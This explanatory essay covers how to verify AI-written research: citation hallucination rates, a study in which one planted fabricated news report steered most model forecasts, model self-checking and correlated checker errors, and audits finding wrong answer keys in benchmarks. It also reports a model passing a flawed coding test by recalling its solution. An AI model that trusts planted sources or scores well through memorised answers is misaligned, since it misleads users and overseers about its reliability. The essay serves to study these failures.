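Other medical studies found large differences between tools. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 28.3% of 300 references from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 did not exist. *Trust, truth and transparency* found that five of nine models, including two Perplexity tools, invented no references, but 34% of Grok 3's references were invented. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, OpenEvidence was the only chat tool that invented no references. The researchers suggest it may retrieve its references from collections of medical literature instead of generating them.

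AI systems that can search the web still invent some links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten such systems. They counted a link as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links met this standard, though some may have led to real pages that the archive had missed.

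Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran simpler searches, but this difference seems to reflect one product more than deep research in general. There were only two such agents, and Gemini's produced nearly three quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

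Dead links are relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link opens, and let them correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged.

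Replacing dead links with working ones improves a model's results only on whether its links open, a test the best models already pass. The new page may be a good source or merely one that loads. Rao and colleagues measured whether the links opened, but not whether the pages supported the claims.

### A faithful citation of a false source

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested what happens when a source is false. They used a model to write news reports of invented events, then placed one report among the genuine news that other models used to forecast share prices. In a simple system that read five passages, the invented event was the stated reason for 95% of the forecasts. Only 6% of the explanations questioned whether it had happened. Comparing the other explanations with their sources would not have revealed the error.

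Zhang and Stadie then showed each passage on its own to four models and asked whether it was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

The models flagged nearly every fabrication, but also almost half of the real news. All the events, real or invented, were dated after the models' training ended, so the models had no information about them and no way to look them up.

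Suppose one in 100 of the passages that an agent retrieves is fabricated. Out of 10,000 passages, the four models would on average flag 98 of the 100 fabricated ones and about 4,520 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be fabricated. For GLM-5.3 Flash, which flagged the fewest genuine news passages, the figure would be about 4%. In the experiment, where one passage in five was fabricated, the figure across the four models was about 35%.

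The absence of a flag is much more informative. Of the 10,000 passages, about 5,380 would not be flagged, and only two of those would be fabricated. If being unflagged counts as passing a check, the check is very strict, with a false-pass rate of about 2%. An agent that read only unflagged passages would rarely believe a wholly invented report, but it would miss nearly half of the real news. It could also still accept smaller falsehoods, because Zhang and Stadie found that a genuine article with one altered figure could get through such a filter.

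When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. They could evidently tell which passage was the most suspicious, but they were bad at deciding whether a passage was suspicious enough to reject. In ordinary use, nobody tells a model how many passages are fabricated.

A careful journalist would look for a second, independent report of the event. A supervising model in one of the study's forecasting systems came close to doing this. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, it flagged that the event rested on a single news report or was missing from other coverage. But the system let the supervisor replace the forecast only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In most cases the doubt appeared in the written explanation but did not affect the forecast.

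### Readers who don't open the link

Citations can raise a reader's trust in an answer without making it more accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions through a website. The answers appeared with zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw links that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

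Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The study randomly chose which participants saw citations, and ChatGPT wrote the answers in every group, so the cited answers should have been no more accurate than the others. The software searched for the relevant links only after ChatGPT had finished writing, so even those links were not the sources of the answers.

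Participants inspected the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that included them, or about 10%. They gave lower ratings to the answers they had checked. Some may have noticed that a link was irrelevant, while others may have looked at the links because they already doubted the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because participants chose which answers to check.

Lawyers have made the same mistake with more serious results. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court punished a New York lawyer for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. The Tenth Circuit's proposed rule on human verification is aimed at this kind of failure. Looking up each case would have exposed the invented citations. A research tool that could cite only cases in its own database would have prevented them, because every link would have led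 to a real judgment.

A lawyer can confirm that a cited case exists and that the quotation is exact, honestly report both checks, and still mislead the judge, because neither check ensures that the judgment supports the lawyer's argument. Someone has to read the judgment closely enough to notice, for example, that the quoted sentence comes from the court's summary of the losing side's case and not from its own reasoning.

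If a court also makes lawyers certify their checks, it can punish those who skip them. Courts have another advantage over the buyer of a research report, because the opposing lawyer can gain by finding a bad citation. Lawyers therefore have a reason to read the cases they cite, much as the random rechecks in Gujarat gave auditors a reason to take real measurements. The protection is weaker when the other side has no lawyer, or when both sides would benefit from the same misreading of a case.

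## Whether models can check themselves and each other

Most research reports have no opposing lawyer looking for mistakes. The usual substitute is the model that wrote the report or a different one. Models are cheap enough to check every claim, but a model that got a fact wrong while writing may get it wrong again while checking, and a second model may make the same mistake.

### A fuel gauge that always passes

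Philosophers call the first of these problems bootstrapping. The standard example comes from a 2000 paper by Jonathan Vogel, and Titelbaum retells it in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne relies on her car's fuel gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never looked into whether it is, and she has no reason to believe or doubt it. Each day she reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
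3. So the gauge is right today.

After many days of this, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel meant the story as an objection to reliabilism. On a simple reliabilist theory, Roxanne is justified in believing the first step because her eyesight is reliable, and the second because the gauge is reliable. The third follows from the first two, and generalising from many cases is normally a good way to reason. So the theory seems to imply that she is justified in trusting the gauge, although she has never looked in the tank. Stewart Cohen made a similar objection in 2002 and called it the problem of easy knowledge.

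Her reasoning goes wrong because she gets the level of the tank from the gauge, so the level she believes always matches the reading. If the needle had been stuck on "full", she would have collected the same perfect record. Melchior therefore classes bootstrapping with the monotonous methods, which give the same result whatever the facts are.

One reply is that Roxanne doesn't know the tank is full until she has some reason to trust the gauge. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that this over-intellectualises knowledge. A toddler can know that there is a dog in the room without having a view on whether eyesight is reliable. James van Cleve argued that the only alternative to accepting such easy knowledge was scepticism. But Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to accept it unconvincing because he thinks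 the reasoning is circular. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that some reasoning of this kind is legitimate and that fairly modest restrictions on it are enough to protect reliabilism.

As with Sosa's bag of trash, Melchior's diagnosis is about checking, not knowledge. Someone who knows that her keys are in her bag may also know that she isn't mistaken about this, even though she would still believe she wasn't mistaken if she were. Melchior discusses this difficulty in *A Generality Problem for Bootstrapping and Sensitivity*. Roxanne hasn't checked that her gauge is reliable, even if she knows that it is.

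Models get some facts right in one context and wrong in another, and they get other facts wrong every time. A model that checks itself without outside help has a much better chance of catching the first kind of error, because if its answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. Repeating the question doesn't expose an error that the model makes every time. Similarly, a driver who reads a fuel gauge twice in a minute with the engine off may notice a needle that jumps about, but not one that is stuck.

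### Asking the same model again

In 2023, researchers at Meta and ETH Zürich published a procedure that takes advantage of this. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model do four things:

1. Write a draft answer.
2. Write questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Revise the draft to agree with the answers.

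In one example, someone asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates a question about where each was born, answers Chicago and Boston, and removes both names.

The third step works best when the model answers without seeing the draft, because it tends to repeat what it has already written. In the most thorough version, the model answers every question separately and then compares each answer with the draft. Asking "Where was Clinton born?" worked better than asking a yes-or-no question, because models tended to agree with whatever claim the question contained.

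The experiment used Llama 65B, an open model now long out of date. When it listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right. But when asked about the names one at a time, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so it often had the information needed to correct its own list.

Chain-of-verification raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. If the procedure only removed names, it kept about 64% of the correct ones and 23% of the wrong ones. That is a useful check, but nearly two thirds of the names on the revised lists were still wrong, because most of the drafted names were wrong.

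The results were better for short biographies. The share of facts that another automated checker rated as supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell only from 16.6 to 12.3. A system that could search the web still did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of a similar problem in engineering, where a model without outside data may confirm its own wrong answers.

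A month after the chain-of-verification paper, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) published less encouraging results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models solve problems, review their own solutions and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds of review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Many of the wrong options looked plausible, and asking the model to look for problems seems to have pushed it towards them.

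Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, so its score could not fall. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key in this way, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%.

In debate, copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses, reached 83% on the mathematics problems. A single answer reached 76.7%, and a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Voting probably did better because copies that read one another's work start to share mistakes, while separate answers are less likely to repeat the same error. Hiding the draft from the model during chain-of-verification helps in much the same way.

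### Self-checking since 2025

The title of Huang and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, is no longer true as a general statement. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the written reasoning of several open models while the models worked on mathematics. The models often corrected the errors within the same response, even without special training in long reasoning.

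But a planted error is an easy case. The model would probably not have made that mistake, so the error clashes with what it works out next. A model's own errors may fit the rest of its reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) refers to a "self-correction blind spot" in language models.

A model can also check itself unaided by stating how confident it is in each answer. In Sánchez's tests of 2026 models, stated confidence flagged most of Qwen3.8-Max's errors but few of GPT-5.6-sol's.

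Models correct themselves much more reliably when an external check reveals the error. For example, three models in Rao and colleagues' study removed most of their dead links when given a link-testing tool. Coding agents can run their programs and see which tests fail. The model still has to respond sensibly to the result, but it doesn't have to detect the error from its own knowledge.

### The arithmetic of a second checker

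If a model can't find its own stuck needles, perhaps a different model can. Suppose two checkers each pass 20% of false claims, and a claim counts as verified only if both pass it. If they err independently, only 4% of false claims get through. The figure is higher if they tend to pass the same ones. With p for the false-pass rate of each checker and ρ (rho) for the correlation between their errors on false claims:

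share of false claims that both pass = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The correlation is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that always pass the same false claims. At 0.5, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08, so 12% of false claims pass both checkers, three times the rate for independent checkers. The second checker would catch 80% of false claims on its own, but it catches only 40% of those the first one missed.

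A second checker also rejects some true claims. In the earlier batch of 800 true and 200 false claims, 95% of the claims that passed the strict check were true. If two independent checks of that kind were required, 722 true claims and 8 false ones would pass both, so about 99% of the passing claims would be true. If the two checks' results had a correlation of 0.5 on both true and false claims, about 741 true claims and 24 false ones would pass, and the share would be 97%.

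Checkers that share only a source can still make correlated errors. When 40 of the 200 false claims repeated errors in the sources, the strict check's false-pass rate was 35%, because it passed nearly all of those 40. Two independent checks with that rate would both pass about 12% of false claims. But if two checkers consult the same sources and are otherwise independent, both pass about 36 of the 40 and 6 of the other 160, or 21% of all false claims. The shared sources alone produce a correlation of about 0.4 between the checkers' errors.

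### How alike models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions, using public results for 71 models on one set of questions and 349 models on another. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

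These percentages describe only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of ρ. They still matter for a checker that answers each question itself and passes any answer that matches its own. Suppose such a checker also gets half of the questions wrong that another model got wrong. If their wrong answers to those questions matched 60% of the time, the checker would pass 30% of the other model's wrong answers, compared with 17% if its own errors were random.

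Choosing a second model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that errors matched more often between two models from the same company than between models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies. This may be partly because some questions have wrong options that mislead several accurate models. Whatever the cause, shared errors make the second model less useful as a checker.

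Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of agreement between models that adjusts for their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so high agreement between accurate models is expected. An older measure subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement, then divides the difference by its maximum possible value. If the two models agree on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option.

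Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes by this measure, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

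These are correlations, and the researchers could not make a model less similar to its judge without also changing how good it was. The models are also old, and answering an exam question is different from checking a claim against a page. A judge that has the page needs its own knowledge less, so its errors may depend more on how carefully it reads.

### An automated fact-checker and its readers

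The LLM-AggreFact benchmark tests models on that second task, using claims, documents and human labels showing whether each document supports its claim. *GauntletScore*'s system gives such claims to three models, called readers, from different providers. Readers A and B are fast "decision models" that return a probability instead of writing text, and Reader C is a slower general-purpose model. A fixed rule combines their answers, and evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree on it.

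Ernie Hobbs and Jim Hinson, who wrote the paper, founded the company that sells the system, but they tested it with unusual care. They set the rules using separate data, committed in advance to a plan for when to stop, and ran the frozen system once on all 29,320 test claims.

*GauntletScore* reports that its system kept 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 79.5%, about the same as the best rival's on the public leaderboard. The system passed about 23% of unsupported claims. At these rates, in a batch of 800 supported and 200 unsupported claims, it would pass about 655 of the supported claims and 46 of the unsupported ones, so 93% of the claims it passed would be supported.

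The combination beat Readers A and B by about two points each but had no clear advantage over Reader C. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the combination scored 80.0% and Reader C alone scored 79.6%, a gap that could easily be chance. Reader C caught slightly more of the unsupported claims (79.5% against 77.5%) but also rejected more of the supported ones.

This is partly a result of the design. In the two-checker arithmetic, a single objection stops a claim, while GauntletScore usually requires two. Its rule rejects fewer supported claims but lets more unsupported ones through. Hobbs and Hinson defend this tradeoff, arguing that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. One of the system's extra safeguards, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

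Agreement between readers was still informative. When Readers A and B both confidently found a claim supported, which happened for about a fifth of the claims, they were right 98.7% of the time. These were presumably the easier claims, and 78% of all the claims were supported. Adding more judges doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *GauntletScore* describes another 2026 system, RAIM, which combined ten small models and scored about 2.9 points below one leading model, though at roughly 1/64 of the price.

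The test covered only part of what the company sells, because the system was given the document and never had to search for evidence or choose between conflicting sources. Outsiders can recompute the score from the published verdicts, but they can't rerun the system, because its code, rules and choice of models are secret.

### When the labels are doubtful

A gap of a point or two on such a benchmark can also depend on which labels are right. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, including those in LLM-AggreFact. They used models to find 344 items where a well-argued verdict disagreed with the human label, then examined those items themselves. They judged that 117 were mislabeled, 159 were ambiguous, and the models were wrong on only 68. One ambiguous claim had "Red Devils" where the article had "United", so the verdict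 depends on whether the reader knows that both are names for Manchester United.

Removing the ambiguous items and correcting the labels changed the rankings. MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, dropped from second place to fifth of nine. The changes were especially large for AggreFact-CNN, where the number of items labelled unsupported in Seo and colleagues' sample fell from 47 to 21. GauntletScore had its widest lead on this dataset, catching 33 of the 57 claims labelled unsupported, while Reader A caught 21. If many of those 57 labels are wrong or debatable, the lead may partly reflect agreement with them.

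Seo and colleagues warn that their sample's error rate, about 16%, doesn't apply to the full datasets. Their review was also not fully independent of the models, because the reviewers read a model's reasoning before deciding whether the model was right. Wen and colleagues found that people can approve a trained model's wrong answer because it comes with a convincing argument.

Checking whether a claim is true differs from checking whether it is supported. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. The 73% must therefore refer only to the claims it classified, so it gave a correct verdict on about 42% of all claims. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do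 much better. All five made more mistakes on claims stated as facts than on claims worded as opinions, and most claims in a research report are stated as facts.

### What makes a check independent

Roxanne could test her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank, because whatever makes the gauge stick doesn't affect the dipstick. Similarly, a second checker is useful to the extent that whatever causes the first one's errors doesn't affect it.

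Different training provides some of this independence, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that changing the supplier alone provides little. Using different evidence often provides more. If a model misreads the closing date on a government page, a second model reading the same page may well notice the error. If the page itself has the wrong date, the second model needs another document that didn't copy its date from the page, such as the regulator's final decision. GauntletScore counts evidence with a shared origin only once, but the benchmark hardly tested this rule because the only evidence for each claim was the text supplied with it.

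Measuring the world directly can catch errors that every document and every model shares. The engineering colleges in Gujarat took their own readings at the chimneys instead of rereading the auditors' reports. Similarly, running a program tests a claim about what it does. For many claims in a research report, no such test exists or the only one is expensive, so a buyer has to rely on checkers whose errors may be correlated.

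A user can estimate how correlated two checkers' errors are by giving both the same set of false claims. If each checker passes 40 of 200 false claims and their errors are independent, about 8 claims should pass both. If 24 pass both, the correlation is 0.5, and the second checker catches only 40% of the false claims that the first one missed, compared with 80% of all 200. The estimate applies only to the kinds of error the user included, and the user has to be right about which claims are false.

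## What audits miss when the answer key is wrong

Researchers who need claims for such a test often take them from a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with an answer key. Companies also use benchmarks to measure their models' accuracy. If an answer in the key is wrong, a model gains a point for repeating the mistake and loses one for answering correctly.

Auditors can check a benchmark in two ways. A compliance audit checks whether the builders followed the steps they promised, such as having two people review each question. A truth audit checks some of the answers against a standard the builders didn't supply, as the engineering colleges did when they took their own pollution readings in Gujarat. A compliance audit can uncover skipped steps, but it can't show that the steps catch errors, which is a matter of foundational validity.

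### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the process:

1. An expert submitted a question with a short answer and a detailed solution.
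2. Several leading models tried to answer it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the question and suggested improvements.
4. The organisers and a second group of reviewers chose the best questions.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to the reviewers. The first public version contained 3,000 of them, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam results*. The organisers then invited the public to report errors and recruited students from top universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

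A compliance audit would probably have found little wrong with this. But the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if doing so took more than five minutes, and they estimated that a whole review would take three to five. Few people can solve a graduate-level problem in that time, so the reviewers were mostly judging whether a question was clear, difficult and in the right format, and a question with a wrong answer could easily pass.

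Contributors also had a good reason to find questions that models seemed to get wrong. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. A contributor who made a mistake in the answer would see every model marked wrong and might conclude that the question was hard.

### What other reviewers found

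In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and independent experts to examine the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that there were 321 of these questions. FutureHouse found that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points, directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), which quotes the company's post. The literature supported about half of the answers, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

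One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, they predict that it would be a solid, and published figures for the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

Another question was how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer in the key was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit only to vials and requiring staff to use an ampule immediately. FutureHouse thought the confusion might have come from a slide on a Californian government website, which also leads AI research agents to answer "one hour". An auditor who relied on the same slide would have confirmed the key.

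Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set from a sample of 200 questions, so sampling alone gives an uncertainty of about five points either way. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that they would keep correcting.

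They argue that one reviewer can easily miss evidence, such as a decades-old paper that proves the answer right, and that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which no literature search could confirm. These are fair objections to the 29%, which is the share of answers that conflict with published evidence, not the share that are false. The lower figures are also imperfect, because the question's author could reply to the reviewers, which corrects some of their mistakes but may also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. Even 15% would be a lot of doubtful answers for a test that people use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points.

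Reviewers have since found errors in other subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The sample included only text questions that required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, so the 16% error rate may not apply to other physics questions.

The largest review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba, a Chinese company that also develops AI models. The team checked all 2,500 questions, using outside experts, its own experts and several models. It accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Its list of defects includes ambiguous wording, bad notation and faulty explanations, so the questions it revised or could not settle, nearly three quarters of the total, did not necessarily have wrong answers.

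Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revisions, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original statement or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole improvement, they make up between 18% and 33% of the benchmark, which is close to what the smaller reviews found. However, Zhai and colleagues consulted models' answers while finding and fixing errors. Experts made the final decisions, but some of the improvement may come from revisions that moved the answer key towards the answers models tend to give.

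### Why hard questions collect wrong answers

Keeping only the questions that models fail can greatly increase the share with wrong answer keys, even if contributors rarely make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong keys. The models correctly answer 85% of the 950 sound questions, so about 142 of those are kept. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked wrong, so nearly all of those are kept, say 49. The other one is dropped because a model made the same mistake as the contributor. Of the 191 questions kept, 49 have wrong keys, which is about 26%, compared with 5% before the selection.

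About 19% of the candidates survive in this example, close to the ratio of 13,000 to 70,000 in Humanity's Last Exam. The comparison is loose because contributors may have tried several versions of the same question, and nobody knows how many of their original answers were wrong.

Better models make this problem worse. If they could answer 97% of the sound questions, only about 28 of those would remain alongside the 49 faulty ones, and more than 60% of the benchmark's answer keys would be wrong. A careful review after the selection could remove most of the errors. In the original example, reviewers who caught 80% of the wrong keys would leave about 10 among 152 questions, or 7%. If they checked only clarity and difficulty, the error rate would stay at 26%.

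*UGMathBench* (2025), a benchmark of university mathematics, shows a smaller effect of this kind in real data. Researchers examined 300 versions of 100 problems, choosing problems on which OpenAI's o1-mini had failed at least one version. They found 19 faulty versions (6.3%), but estimated that only about 2.7% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Some of the faults came from a homework system designed for students, which could leave a variable undefined when a model was given the problem on its own.

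### Tests that reject working programs

Coding benchmarks usually have tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a real software fault and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

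OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). One task is to produce diagrams that show Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails.

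OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which means at least 16.4% of the full 500 are faulty. The tests for the other 362 tasks probably don't reject most correct solutions, since o3 regularly passed them, but some may accept incorrect ones. Auditors who look only at failures will tend to miss these tests, because an incorrect solution that passes is not recorded as a failure.

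OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, since they grade its models, but it published examples that other programmers can examine. It also reported evidence that casts doubt on high scores, including its own. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model can therefore do well on a faulty test because it saw the solution in training, in which case its score is a poor measure of how it would handle a new problem.

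In the same post, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five for each flagged task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

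These percentages refer to the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. They are calculated as if the 445 unflagged tasks were sound, but neither team reviewed those in depth, so the real figure is higher if the filter missed any flawed tasks. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a contributor who had audited every task reported that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. That is roughly consistent with OpenAI's totals, which fall to between 23% and 25% without the tasks whose main fault was a test so lenient that an incomplete solution can pass it.

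The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed a detail missing from the description, or memorized the original solution, but it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### Two random samples

To find the error rate of a whole benchmark, an auditor can check every item or a random sample. *SALUS* (2026) reports a random audit of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions in everyday language into database queries. The researchers reviewed 200 of its 1,534 development tasks by hand and found errors in 68, or 34%. If they judged those tasks correctly, the rate for all 1,534 is probably between 27% and 41%. BIRD's own team also reviewed the benchmark by hand, but the update it published in November 2025 left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks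 unchanged.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, seriously underestimated the error rate in its FrontierMath benchmark despite checking a random sample of problems. The benchmark contains original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) say in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20.

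By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch said it believed most of these flags were valid but still wanted people to check them. The following month it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The 42% covers the whole benchmark, so it has no sampling error, but it may include mistakes too small to change an answer.

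The most likely explanation for most of the difference is that the second reviewers missed errors, although the benchmark had grown since 2024 and the newer problems may have been worse. If a third of the problems in their sample were faulty and they found faults in 5%, they caught only about 15% of the faulty ones. This is understandable, since fully checking one problem would take days.

The error affected what Epoch AI concluded about AI. Before the 2026 review, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious, according to its article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. After setting aside that 10%, Epoch concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. But if about a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors could explain every problem that seemed out of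 reach.

### How many claims to check

The buyer of a long report can use the same method without checking every claim. Suppose a share e of the claims are false and she checks n claims chosen at random. The chance that all n are true is (1 − e)ⁿ. If 5% of the claims are false, she will find no error in 59 checks only 4.8% of the time. So if she checks 59 claims and finds no error, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the report's claims are false.

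She needs to check more claims if she wants a stricter limit or finds an error. The table shows how many claims she must plan to check for 95% confidence.

| Errors found | Fewer than 10% false | Fewer than 5% false | Fewer than 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 |

These numbers hardly depend on the length of the report, as long as it has many more claims than she checks and she selects them at random. If she checks only the claims with the most convenient sources, she learns little about the others from a clean result. The limit is an average over the whole report, so 3% of all claims could be false but 20% of the financial figures. If she cares mostly about the financial figures, she should draw her 59 claims from them.

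The calculation assumes that she recognises every false claim she checks. If she catches only a share s of them, the chance of finding no error is (1 − s × e)ⁿ, and finding no errors in 59 checks shows only that s × e is below 5%. Up to 10% of the claims could then be false if she catches half of the false ones she checks, and up to about 33% if she catches 15%, the share estimated above for the second reviewers.

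When her reference standard contains the same mistakes as the report, s is zero for those mistakes, and no number of checks will reveal them. Suppose 100 claims in a report on pharmacy rules came from the slide that misled the research agents, and all 100 are wrong. If she compares them with the slide, she will pass every one. Checking all 100 instead of 59 would only make her more confident in the wrong claims.

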